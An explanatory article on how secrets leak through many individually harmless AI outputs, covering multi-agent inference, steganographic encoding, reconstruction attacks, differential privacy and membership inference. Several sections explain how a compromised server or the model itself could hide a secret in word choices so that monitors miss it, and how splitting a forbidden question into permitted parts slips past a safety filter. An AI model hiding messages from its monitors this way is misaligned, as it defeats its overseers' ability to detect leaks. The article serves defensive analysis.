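# Slow leakage of secrets through many individually innocuous model outputs

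## How harmless outputs add up to a secret

An AI system can disclose a secret through many outputs, none of which states it. An output is one response that a model or server returns, such as a chat answer, a reply to another program or a call to a software tool. Each output may depend on the secret so slightly that nobody would learn anything from it alone, but someone who collects enough outputs can combine them to work out the secret. The secret may be text from the model's training data, a user's password, the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot, or the model's own weights, abilities or traits. Statistical databases had this problem before language models existed, because a series of harmless totals can expose a single person's record.

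Suppose a company runs three AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to look things up and act for the company. One agent matches customer numbers to names. Another lists what each customer number bought. The third holds insurance claims, which link products to diagnoses. Someone who asks each agent a routine question can work out that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit, has no diagnosed heart condition, and is probably worried about his heart. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) uses this case to illustrate "compositional privacy leakage". No single agent held this information about John, so a filter on any one agent's answers would have nothing to remove.

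Most safeguards use per-output inspection, in which a filter, a classifier or a human reader judges each output or query alone. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) observe in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in AI agents, that current output filters target the simple case where an agent states sensitive data to someone with no right to it. The alternative is population-level detection, which tests whether many outputs, queries or accounts look abnormal together.

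Patil and colleagues found some evidence that pooling helps when they had an attacking agent question defending agents in 119 scenarios. Defenders that only reasoned step by step about each question refused as few as 31 to 39% of the sensitive ones, depending on the model. Defenders that shared their histories, and any one of which could veto an answer, refused 86 to 90%. The gap is large, but it can't be attributed to pooling alone, because these defenders also had a list of sensitive fragments to watch for, and the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan of whom to ask for what. John's secret was also split into only three large pieces, whereas in the cases that are hardest to police, thousands of outputs each carry a faint statistical trace.

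### Inference and encoding

Secrets leak through accumulated outputs in two ways. In inference, an outsider deduces the secret from honest outputs that were not intended to reveal it. The agents that exposed John, for example, each answered truthfully. In encoding, a compromised server or the model itself puts the secret in the outputs for a receiver who knows how to read them. A reply can serve the user well and still contain a hidden message. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) gives the example of a sender and a receiver who agree that certain word choices represent bits.

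Inference and encoding have different weak points. An outsider who relies on inference usually has to ask questions, often thousands, and the questions leave a record. How much they learn depends on how strongly the secret happens to influence honest answers. The provider can weaken that influence by rounding figures, withholding probabilities or adding noise. The strictest version of this remedy is differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change the probabilities of what is released.

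With encoding, the sender controls the strength of the trace and can make it fainter by accepting a slower leak. The receiver may not need to ask anything unusual, because ordinary traffic can carry the message. But encoding involves tampering, so a provider that can establish what the output would have been without it can compare that with what the server sent. This comparison doesn't help against inference, which uses outputs that haven't been altered.

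Usage varies between authors. Lahjouji and Colaco reserve "inference" for deduction from a single response and use "composition" when someone combines two or more. For slow leakage, whether the outputs were honest is a more useful distinction than how many of them the outsider needed.

### Tokens, bits and the size of the secret

Both inference and encoding exploit the fact that a language model's output is partly random. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text before computing the next. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) treated written language the same way, as a source that picks each symbol with probabilities that depend on the symbols before it.

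An output is therefore a sample. The same prompt can produce "however" one time and "but" the next, and a reader can infer little about the underlying probabilities from either word. If a secret slightly changes those probabilities, the only visible effect is in how often each word appears, and a reader needs many outputs to measure that accurately.

Shannon also supplied the unit of measurement, the bit. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities one can tell apart. Calculations often use natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2, which gives results in natural units, or nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A system's leakage rate is the average number of bits about the secret that one output, or one token, reveals.

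How much a given leakage rate matters depends on the size of the secret. A typical strong encryption key is 256 bits long. The weights of a large model, the numbers it learns in training, can fill a terabyte, which is eight trillion bits, or about 31 billion times as much. At one bit per output, leaking the key takes 256 outputs and leaking the weights takes eight trillion. A leak slow enough for a provider to reasonably ignore if it had only weights to protect could therefore still expose every key it owns.

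### One bit in 8,600 outputs

The smallest possible secret is a single bit. Suppose that once in every output, a model has to choose between two wordings that mean the same thing, such as "however" and "but". It chooses "however" with probability 0.50 if the bit is 0 and 0.52 if the bit is 1. The arithmetic is the same whether this difference is an accident that an outsider has noticed or a signal that someone has planted.

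An outsider who starts with even odds that the bit is 1 should multiply those odds by 0.52/0.50, or 1.04, after reading one "however", and by 0.48/0.50, or 0.96, after reading one "but". One output therefore changes the odds by at most 4%, which moves the outsider's belief from 50% to about 51% or 49%. A filter that flags every output containing "however" does no better, since it flags 52% of outputs when the bit is 1 and 50% when the bit is 0. Moving the threshold won't help, because the output can take only two values and both are common whether the bit is 0 or 1.

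Over many outputs the multiplications accumulate. Logarithms turn them into sums: each "however" adds about 0.0392 to a running score, and each "but" takes away about 0.0408. If the bit is 1, the score goes up on 52% of outputs and down on 48%, so its average gain per output is

0.52 × ln(0.52/0.50) + 0.48 × ln(0.48/0.50) ≈ 0.0008 nats.

This average is the relative entropy between the two distributions. It measures how far one is from the other and determines how fast evidence builds up as someone pools samples. The average gain is only about a fiftieth of the amount by which any single output changes the score, so a short run of outputs looks like noise. If the bit is 0, the score falls at almost exactly the same average rate. To get the error rate down to 0.1%, the outsider needs odds of about 1,000 to 1, which is a score of ln(1000), or 6.9. Dividing 6.9 by the average gain of 0.0008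 gives roughly 8,600 outputs.

The method behind that division is the sequential probability ratio test from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The observer updates the score after every observation and keeps sampling until it reaches an upper limit, where the observer accepts one hypothesis, or a lower limit, where the observer accepts the other. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives the average number of observations as essentially the required score divided by the relative entropy.

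Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with the same error rates. An outsider who fixed the number of outputs in advance would need about 24,000 for the same certainty. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculated the saving over such a fixed-size test in the limiting case where each observation moves the score only slightly, which describes the example well. When the two error rates are equal, the saving is always between 36% and 75%, and at an error rate of 0.1% it is 64%.

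The number of outputs an outsider needs depends much more on the strength of the tilt than on the degree of certainty they want. Cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number, to about 17,000, while halving the tilt quadruples it.

| Chance of "however" if the bit is 1 (0.50 if it is 0) | Largest change in the odds from one output | Relative entropy (nats) | Outputs needed on average at a 0.1% error rate |
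|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20% | 0.02 | 340 |
| 0.52 | 4% | 0.0008 | 8,600 |
| 0.51 | 2% | 0.0002 | 35,000 |
| 0.501 | 0.2% | 0.000002 | 3.5 million |

These figures assume that the outputs are independent of each other and that the outsider knows both probabilities. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Wald's limits on the error rates still hold without independence, but the formula for the average number of observations does not. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), which uses Wald's rule to estimate how many tokens it takes to tell two language models apart, acknowledges that the usual assumptions about language are approximations, because a word can depend on others arbitrarily far back. The second assumption is plausible for encoding, since sender and receiver can agree on the probabilities. For inference, the outsider may first have to learn how often the model normally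 writes "however", which takes more outputs. If the true frequency falls between the two the outsider assumed, Wald's test can even take longer than a test of fixed size.

The leakage rate is lower than the relative entropy. An outsider who starts from even odds learns about 0.0003 bits from the first output. If every later output added as much, about 3,500 outputs would convey one bit. They would actually convey less, because an outsider who is already 95% sure learns less from the next "however" than one who is undecided.

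The same levelling-off happens with any secret. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2024) proves that total leakage approaches the amount of information in the secret exponentially fast as observations accumulate. It also illustrates how unreliable early observations are, using a survey that asks people whether they have a criminal record. The organisers reverse each published answer with probability 1/6. If half the participants have a record, one published "no" makes a reader 5/6 sure that the person has none. A second, independently scrambled answer of "yes" puts the reader back at one half. Enough observations will distinguish any two values of the secret unless both lead to exactly the same distribution of outputs.

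Experiments on language models fit the inverse relation between leakage and effort. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) attacked seven models in three ways: extracting hidden prompts, eliciting harmful text, and recovering articles that the models had supposedly unlearned. They estimated how many bits each query leaked and found that doubling the leak roughly halved the number of queries an attack took. Attackers who saw only the text of the answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the model's numerical scores for candidate tokens needed about a hundred, and those who could read the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. The relation held for attackers who adapted each query to the previous reply, but it broke down for those who only paraphrased a fixed set of requests, and they needed far more queries. The leakage rate therefore indicates what a competent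 attacker can achieve, but it may greatly overstate what a clumsy one can.

At the rate in the worked example, a server that leaked a 256-bit key one bit at a time would need about 2.2 million outputs. A service that returns ten million outputs a day produces that many in a little over five hours. With a good error-correcting code, instead of sending each bit separately, the server could in principle leak the key in fewer than 900,000 outputs. At the original rate, the terabyte of weights would take nearly 70 quadrillion outputs, or about 19 million years. Real leaks could go much faster, because an ordinary answer runs to hundreds of tokens and can contain many tilted choices, but leaking the weights in a practical time would still require far more information per output than leaking a key.

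### The same arithmetic for the defender

Pooling outputs strengthens the signal for the provider as well as the outsider. A provider that knew the telltale wording, its normal frequency and which outputs to check could detect the change in frequency after about as many outputs as the outsider needs to read the bit. In practice, a provider seldom knows these things, and each missing piece makes detection harder.

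A monitor may not know the code that links word choices to the secret's bits. A sender with many bits to transmit can raise the chance of "however" to 0.52 for a 1 and lower it to 0.48 for a 0. If ones and zeros are equally common, the overall share of "however" stays at 0.50, so counting the word across all outputs doesn't reveal the tilt. The monitor can find it only by sorting the outputs according to the bit they carry.

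The defender may not know which accounts or time window the sender is using. Suppose that the sender raises the share of "however" to 0.52 in only one output in ten. The overall share is then 0.502, the relative entropy falls by a factor of 100, and a defender who pools all the outputs needs about 860,000 of them instead of 8,600. This dilution also makes the sender wait longer. Under stated conditions, the trade-off follows a square-root law, in which the amount that someone can hide undetected grows only with the square root of the amount of cover.

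The defender therefore has to search. If it considers 1,000 possible wordings, 1,000 groups of accounts and 100 time windows, it has 100 million combinations to test. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that each test fires once in a thousand times when nothing is wrong, the search yields around 100,000 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole search at 0.1%, the defender must raise the required score from 6.9 to about 25, which takes about 32,000 outputs. The data needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of combinations, so even a much larger search is less demanding than its size suggests. But the outsider had already learned the bit after 8,600 outputs, and the defender can search only for codes that it has thought of.

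False alarms are just as serious a problem for a detector that judges outputs one at a time. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it raises 10,000 false alarms a day on ten million harmless outputs. Ten million a day is a modest volume. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), OpenAI alone passed a billion users by July 2026, and one message a day from 1% of them would produce that many outputs. If another 100 outputs that day were part of a leak and the detector caught them all, about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

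Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect break-ins on computer networks, because break-ins are so rare among the events these systems examine. Detectors for AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that scored a random attack higher than a random non-attack 88% of the time. It still produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases, and when they made up 0.1%, only one alert in 250 was correct.

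Testing accounts instead of outputs eases the problem. If a million accounts produce the ten million outputs, the provider runs a million tests a day and expects 1,000 false alarms, and each test uses more evidence. The leaker can respond by using more accounts and doing less with each.

False alarms also accumulate over time. A defender who runs one test a day on fresh data, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, has a 31% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Rechecking a growing dataset with a test designed for a fixed sample is no safer, since random fluctuations will eventually push the result past the threshold. Wald's running score avoids this problem because, if nothing is wrong, the chance that it ever reaches odds of 1,000 to 1 is at most one in a thousand, however often the defender checks. Statisticians have since generalised the idea to e-processes, running scores of evidence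 with the same guarantee. The guarantee applies to each score separately, however, so a provider that keeps one for each of a million accounts may still face up to a thousand false alarms.

These numbers depend on the secret, who is leaking it and what the defender can observe. Cases differ in how much one output reveals, how many outputs are enough to reveal the secret, what a defender misses by inspecting outputs one at a time, and what a test over all the outputs together can and cannot catch.

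## A database rebuilt from approximate answers

A hospital might let researchers ask how many patients in a group have a disease, but never whether one particular patient has it. For extra protection, it might add a small error to every count. Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* that if the errors are small and the questions numerous, the answers still determine almost every record. Researchers now call inferring records from permitted answers in this way a reconstruction attack.

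### Four people, four questions

Suppose a database holds one value for each of four people, 1 for yes or 0 for no, and gives only exact totals for pairs. The total is 1 for persons 1 and 2, 1 for persons 2 and 3, 2 for persons 1 and 3, and 1 for persons 3 and 4.

The first three totals add up to 4 and count persons 1, 2 and 3 twice each, so the values for these three people add up to 2. Subtracting the total for persons 2 and 3 leaves 1 for person 1. Person 2 therefore has 0, person 3 has 1 and person 4 has 0. With yes-or-no values, the total of 2 is enough to show that both people have a 1. But the same subtraction works for salaries, where no single total reveals what anyone earns.

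A filter that blocks questions about individuals would pass all four questions. A monitor that kept a log could refuse to give the total for persons 1 and 3, because that total completes a triangle of pairs and fixes three values. But its refusals mustn't depend on the data. If the database refused to answer whenever a pair's total was 0 or 2, to avoid exposing both people, the outsider could infer from each refusal that the two values were equal.

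Adding error to the answers helps protect a database this small. If each of the four answers might be off by 1, 12 of the 16 possible databases would fit them. The same precaution is much weaker in a large database.

### Why small errors fail

In Dinur and Nissim's theorem, the database has n records, each question asks for the total of a secret value over a random subset of people, and every answer may be wrong by up to some amount E. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result in its modern form. If E is well below the square root of n, an outsider can recover all but E² of the records, up to a constant factor, with a number of questions proportional to n. The outsider already knows enough about the people to tell them apart, lacks only their secret values, and never asks about anyone by name.

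The attack works by elimination. Suppose the database has a million records and each answer can be off by up to 25. A random question covers about half a million people, so if half of all people have the trait, the true answer is about 250,000 and the error is at most about 0.01%. The outsider looks for a candidate database, a complete list of a million guesses, that matches every answer to within 25.

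Suppose a candidate is wrong about 40,000 people. Some of its mistakes are false 1s, which raise a total, and others are false 0s, which lower it. Even if the candidate has equal numbers of each, a random question will rarely include equal numbers of both. The typical imbalance is half the square root of 40,000, or 100. The answer is within 25 of the truth, and the candidate's total must be within 25 of the answer, so the candidate remains possible only if the imbalance is 50 or less. That happens at most 39% of the time.

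A candidate database with many mistakes can easily fit one answer, but its chance of fitting them all shrinks with each question. There are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 candidates, and after about 750,000 questions the probability that any candidate with 40,000 or more mistakes still fits every answer is negligible. Any database that fits all the answers is therefore almost certainly right about more than 96% of the people. If the values were originally as unpredictable as coin tosses, each answer reveals on average about one bit about the whole database, or a millionth of a bit per person. An inspector who looked at one answer would see a slightly inaccurate count of a quarter of a million people.

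Nobody can check that many candidates one by one. Dinur and Nissim's efficient attack lets each guess be any fraction between 0 and 1, which turns the search into a linear programming problem that a computer can solve quickly. It then rounds each fraction to 0 or 1.

A candidate that is wrong about a fixed share of the records produces a gap proportional to the square root of n, so the errors in the database's answers must be at least that large to hide it. Surveying a random half of the records produces errors of about the same size, so a database that stops the attack can be no more accurate than such a survey.

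An outsider who can ask more questions can tolerate far more error. Dinur and Nissim also showed that someone who asks about every possible subset can recover 80% of the values even when each answer is off by as much as 5% of n. If a candidate had more than 20% of the values wrong, the question covering exactly its false 0s, or the one covering exactly its false 1s, would reveal a discrepancy too large for the error to explain. But for 300 people this takes more questions than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the attack is only a proof that large errors aren't safe in principle.

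The efficient attack is practical. It can work with ordinary counts of people who share a few attributes, such as eye colour, hair colour and month of birth, instead of counts over purely random subsets, though Cohen and colleagues note that some simpler families of questions are much safer. Efficient reconstruction is possible even if only three quarters of the answers have small errors. Some of the same researchers reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent such attacks while adding less noise than the theory requires.

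But stopping reconstruction doesn't guarantee privacy. A database that answered from a random half of its records would defeat the attack, since nobody could recover the records it left out, but it could still expose everyone in the half it used.

### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tried reconstruction on its own publications. It had released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. To protect the 308.7 million people it had counted, the Bureau had swapped some households' records between places and published totals from the swapped file. It treated that file as confidential but assumed that the totals were safe to publish.

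*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to rebuild each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, this takes a minute by hand. One table shows a single resident, who is white. Another shows a white man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that the resident isn't Hispanic. Larger blocks need software that searches for a list of people consistent with every table. Only one such list exists for a block with 16 residents in Jefferson County, Alabama.

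To find out how often this happens, the researchers calculated how much two lists for each block could differ and still fit the tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list fit. Across the whole country, at most 20.1% of the records in their reconstruction could be wrong. An outsider could do the same calculation from public data and learn which records were certain. Using 34 sets of tables instead of 32 raised the number of people in fully determined blocks from 83 million to 97 million.

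"Certain" here means that the reconstruction matched the swapped file, not people's original responses. The reconstruction gave most adults' ages as ranges and contained no names. The researchers attached names by linking the rebuilt records to other databases on address, sex and age, then checked the inferred race and ethnicity against the original responses.

Critics focused on this step. *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (Hullman, 2021) reported the Bureau's worst-case figures, which assumed an outsider who knew the names and addresses in the census file itself. About 180 million matches, or 58% of the population, were correct. The demographer Steven Ruggles replied that such a total means little without knowing how many matches an outsider would get by chance, and that the experiment did not do much better than "a roll of the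 dice". His objection has merit, because in a block where nearly everyone is white, a guess of "white" is usually right without any reconstruction.

Abowd and colleagues therefore looked separately at people for whom guessing from the neighbours always fails. Each was the only person of their sex and age group in their block, and their race or ethnicity differed from the block's most common one. In the fully determined blocks, the researchers inferred the responses of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. This result answers Ruggles's objection for about 1% of the population, and it is a better measure of the harm than either the 97 million or the 180 million.

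Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) raised a different objection. They argued that older methods can prevent reconstruction if an agency uses them properly, and that the size of the area covered by its exact counts matters more than the choice of method. The Alabama block supports their point about size, since the same tables for a whole county would have fitted many different lists. But the people who draw voting districts need figures for small areas, and Abowd and colleagues concluded that the alternatives they tested would either have left the records exposed or damaged those figures too much.

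### A limit on total leakage

Dinur and Nissim's theorem led directly to differential privacy, which the Bureau adopted for the 2020 census. The definition compares two databases, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A method of answering questions is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

probability of S given D ≤ e^ε × probability of S given D′ + δ.

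ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can shift the probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare cases in which that limit fails. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, no answer can change an outsider's odds about anyone's record by more than about 1%, whatever else the outsider knows. If the secret bit is treated as a person's record, the choice between "however" and "but" in the earlier example met the same definition with ε of about 0.04.

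Changing one record changes a count by at most 1, so a database can reach a given ε by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, the noise averages about 100 people.

What makes the definition useful against slow leakage is that it comes with rules for adding up many answers, known as composition. By the simplest rule, the epsilons add. If a database gives 10,000 answers at ε = 0.01 each, the total is 100. Since e^100 is a number with 44 digits, that amounts to no guarantee at all. The advanced composition theorem gives a better figure in return for a small δ. For k answers, the total is at most

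ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1).

With k = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = one in a million, the first term is 5.26 and the second is 1.01, for a total of about 6.3.

The theorem improves on simple addition because 10,000 noisy answers are very unlikely to all point the same way. Most of the evidence cancels out, as it did in the running score for "however" and "but". The first term allows for bad luck and grows with the square root of the number of answers. The second term is the steady drift that remains after the cancelling, and it grows in proportion to the number of answers. With these values, the second term becomes larger than the first after about 280,000 answers.

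| Answers at ε = 0.01 | Total by simple addition | Total by advanced composition (δ = one in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 153 |

A total ε of 6.3 still lets the outsider multiply the odds about someone by more than 500 in the worst case. A provider can instead choose the total first, as a privacy budget, and divide it among the answers. To keep the total at 1 over 10,000 answers, each answer could have an ε of only 0.0018, and the average noise would rise from 100 people to about 540. For a fixed budget, the noise has to grow with the square root of the number of answers. When there are as many answers as records, the noise is around the square root of the number of records, which is where Dinur and Nissim's efficient attack stops working.

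Once a provider has used up the budget, it must stop answering questions about those records or abandon the guarantee. Waiting doesn't restore the budget, because people keep what they have already learned. A statistical agency can plan for this because it decides in advance what to publish, but a service that takes new questions every day can't.

Another weakness is that users can pool their answers. If each user has a budget of 1, a hundred users working together have a budget of 100. The provider can prevent this by making all users share one budget, but then a single heavy user can use it up.

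Even an agency that can plan its releases must give up some accuracy to protect confidentiality, and in the United States that loss has become a political issue. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned adding random noise to any Census Bureau statistics. The bureau must instead make its figures coarser or, as a last resort, withhold them. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the ban also covers swapping and acknowledges that less detail may be available for small areas and groups.

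A department spokesperson told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, carried by Michigan Public, 2026). Abowd, who led the move to differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, said most political mapmakers would probably find the coarser figures unusable. A privacy researcher who blogs as Ted argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026) that reconstruction amounts to solving a system of equations, which is far easier when every figure is exact. The four-person database shows why. Rounding or grouping can still protect people, but only if the agency publishes few enough figures that the equations have many solutions.

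### Language models on a budget

A chat model may return millions of outputs a day, so a privacy budget that each output draws on would soon run out. A developer can avoid this by using the whole budget during training. Ordinary training computes how to adjust the model's weights to better predict each text in a batch, then applies the average adjustment. Private training caps the size of each text's adjustment and adds random noise to the sum, which limits how much any one text can influence the weights. The developer adds up the privacy loss from all the training steps with composition rules like the ones above.

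Anything computed from a differentially private result, without going back to the data, is equally private. The guarantee therefore covers every output the finished model produces, and outsiders can't weaken it by pooling accounts. It also limits membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to decide whether a given text was in its training data.

Training with differential privacy lowers a model's quality. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. In Google's comparison, it performed about as well as models trained without privacy protection five years earlier. The guarantee applies to each sequence, so if someone's phone number appears in ten sequences, the guarantee for the number weakens to an ε of 20, which is close to no protection. Private training also protects only the training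 data, not the documents that a company gives a finished model to consult, such as patient files or customer emails.

For those documents, the provider has to use the budget as the model writes. In one approach, the model predicts the next token many times, each time with a different private document in its context, and the provider compares each prediction with one made without any document. The provider limits how much any document can change the prediction, averages the results, and draws the token from the averaged probabilities. This random draw, which language models already use to pick words, serves as the noise.

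Suppose the model averages the effects of 100 documents, each of which can raise or lower the logarithm of a token's weight by at most 1. Replacing one document then changes the average by at most 0.02. Because the other tokens' weights can change too, any token's probability changes by a factor of at most e^0.04, so each token has an ε of 0.04. For an answer of 500 tokens, the total ε is 20 by simple addition, or about 5.5 by the advanced composition theorem with a δ of one in a million. A second answer of the same length raises the total under the advanced theorem to 8.3.

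With 1,000 documents instead of 100, the privacy loss from the first answer would be less than 0.5, but the model would have to make ten times as many predictions for every token. InvisibleInk, a 2025 method that caps differences in this way, used about an eighth of the computing that earlier methods needed for text of the same quality, but still several times as much as ordinary generation.

A text written this way can include what many of the documents have in common, such as the usual side effects of a drug, but a fact that appears in only one of them barely affects the wording. The guarantee is meant to ensure this, so more computing can't make the method useful to a doctor who wants to know what one patient's file contains.

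### Withheld knowledge

Differential privacy protects individual records, but a provider may also want to withhold general knowledge that a model has learned from many sources, such as how to make a weapon. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea of a leakage limit to this problem. It considers an attacker who breaks a forbidden question into permitted ones and combines the replies.

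Their measure of leakage depends on how confident the outsider is in the correct forbidden answer before the exchange (p) and after it (q):

leakage = q × ln(q/p).

An outsider whose confidence in the right answer rises from 10% to 90% has gained 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the gain is only 0.02, because the outsider will still almost certainly not act on the right answer. Unlike differential privacy, the measure ignores anything that makes the outsider more confident in a wrong or harmless answer.

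The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged. A small model split each question into parts and asked a larger model about them, while the filter checked every question and reply. On the biology questions, this leaked about twice as much as a standard jailbreak, which tries to trick the larger model into answering directly. Average leakage was 0.95 against 0.43 with one attacking model and 0.59 against 0.28 with another. On the chemistry questions, the advantage was clear with only one of the two attacking models. An attack typically involved six exchanges, but the filter raised only 0.03 to 0.34 flags per attack on average, so most attacks raised none.

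Glukhov and colleagues then proved their own composition rule. If a defence limits the expected leakage from any one exchange to ε, then k exchanges leak at most k × ε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. To meet the limit, they proposed a randomised defence. The provider calculates the maximum expected leakage from a single answer, then returns the model's real answer with probability ε divided by that maximum and otherwise returns nothing.

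The loss of usefulness is easy to calculate. Suppose the worst single answer would leak 0.5 and the provider wants to allow at most 0.1 over ten independent answers. This allows 0.01 of leakage per question, so the provider returns only 2% of answers. Wherever the provider applies the defence, the model keeps 2% of its usefulness, for chemistry students as well as attackers. A better mechanism might preserve more, but Glukhov and colleagues also proved a limit on how much information any mechanism of this kind can give a legitimate user whose question overlaps with the forbidden one.

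The provider would also have to know the most that any question could leak, and there is no obvious way to calculate that for a real model. Even with the right figure, the limit holds only for the number of questions the provider planned for. Someone with ten accounts can ask ten questions from each. If all hundred are the same question and each attempt has a 2% chance of getting a real answer, the chance of getting at least one is 87%. The budget works only if the provider can tell that the ten accounts belong to the same person, and people spread their queries over many accounts to prevent that.

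## A training set recognised from many weak signals

Few developers train language models with differential privacy, so most models have no guaranteed protection against membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a given text was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried this attack on models trained on hospital discharge records, where a person's presence alone reveals that they were a patient.

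Today the outsider may also be an author who suspects that a company trained a model on her books, or an auditor checking a company's account of its training data. In these cases the developer holds the secret, and pooling weak signals helps someone with a legitimate complaint.

### Scoring a single text

Training raises the probability that a model gives to the texts it trains on. An outsider who can see the model's token probabilities can look for this increase by submitting a text, reading off the probability of each token given the ones before it, and averaging the logarithms. An average of −2.50 nats, for example, means that a typical token had a probability of about 8%.

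That number means little on its own, because a standard legal notice is easy to predict and a poem is hard, whether or not the model trained on either. The outsider therefore runs the same text through a reference model that didn't train on it. If the reference model averages −2.60, the text's score is the difference between the two averages, 0.10. The outsider then scores other texts that were not in the training data and sets a threshold at the value that only 1% of them exceed. The outsider counts any text that scores above this threshold as a member of the training set, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

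One reference model can't show how much a score varies by chance from one training run to the next, so the likelihood-ratio attack in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses many. The attacker trains some models with the text and some without it, records the text's score under each, and fits a normal curve to each group's scores. Suppose the scores average −2.60 without the text and −2.55 with it, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the text scores −2.50 under the target model, the "with" curve is about 4.5 times as high there as the "without" curve, so the odds of membership go up by a factor of 4.5. At −2.55 they go up by a factor of 1.6.

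The running score for "however" and "but" used the same kind of ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more members at a given false-alarm rate than one based on this ratio. The attack only approximates that ideal test, because it reduces each model to a single score and assumes the scores are normally distributed.

Carlini and colleagues also argued that researchers were wrong to judge attacks by their average accuracy. They compared two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first harms anyone. A real attack on an image classifier was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting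 the share of members an attack catches at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%. By that measure, their own attack was ten times as effective as earlier ones.

Many papers still report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An attack can have an AUC well above 0.5 and yet reliably identify almost no members.

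### Why single texts are so hard

Early results on large language models were poor. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, a family of open models whose training data is public. For most kinds of text, the AUC stayed below 0.6, even for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. The exception was code, where it reached about 0.7.

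They gave two main reasons. First, developers train on enormous datasets and usually go through them only about once, so no single text has much effect on the model. Second, the line between texts inside and outside the training set is unclear, because they share so much wording. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia articles that the developers had held back also appeared in the training data.

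Many of the tests in which other researchers reported much better results had a flaw. They took members from before the date when a model's developers stopped collecting data and non-members from after it, so an attack could succeed by recognising recent text. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested this with "blind" classifiers that used only the texts, not the model. On WikiMIA, a popular benchmark built from old and new Wikipedia pages, the best published attack identified 43.2% of members at a 5% false-alarm rate, while a blind classifier that counted words identified 94.7%. Blind methods also beat the published attacks on the other seven datasets tested, including one where members and non-members were scientific papers posted only a month apart.

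Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, tested the same benchmark by replacing its older Wikipedia pages with pages the models had never trained on. A leading attack still ranked these above the newer pages, with an AUC of 0.7, although the models had not trained on either group.

These results did not settle whether better attacks would work, because almost nobody had the compute to train the reference models that the likelihood-ratio attack needs. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of them, with up to a billion parameters each. Their attacks, using 128 reference models each, clearly beat chance, but under normal training conditions the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. The AUC rose to 0.797 when they trained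 a smaller model on the same data ten times.

The verdicts on individual texts were also unstable. For many texts, the chance of a correct verdict was close to one half, and could fall above or below that depending on the order of the training data. A strong membership signal also did not mean that the model would reproduce a text. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts, 713 were members, but Hayes and colleagues estimated that even the easiest of these to extract would take about 230,000 attempts.

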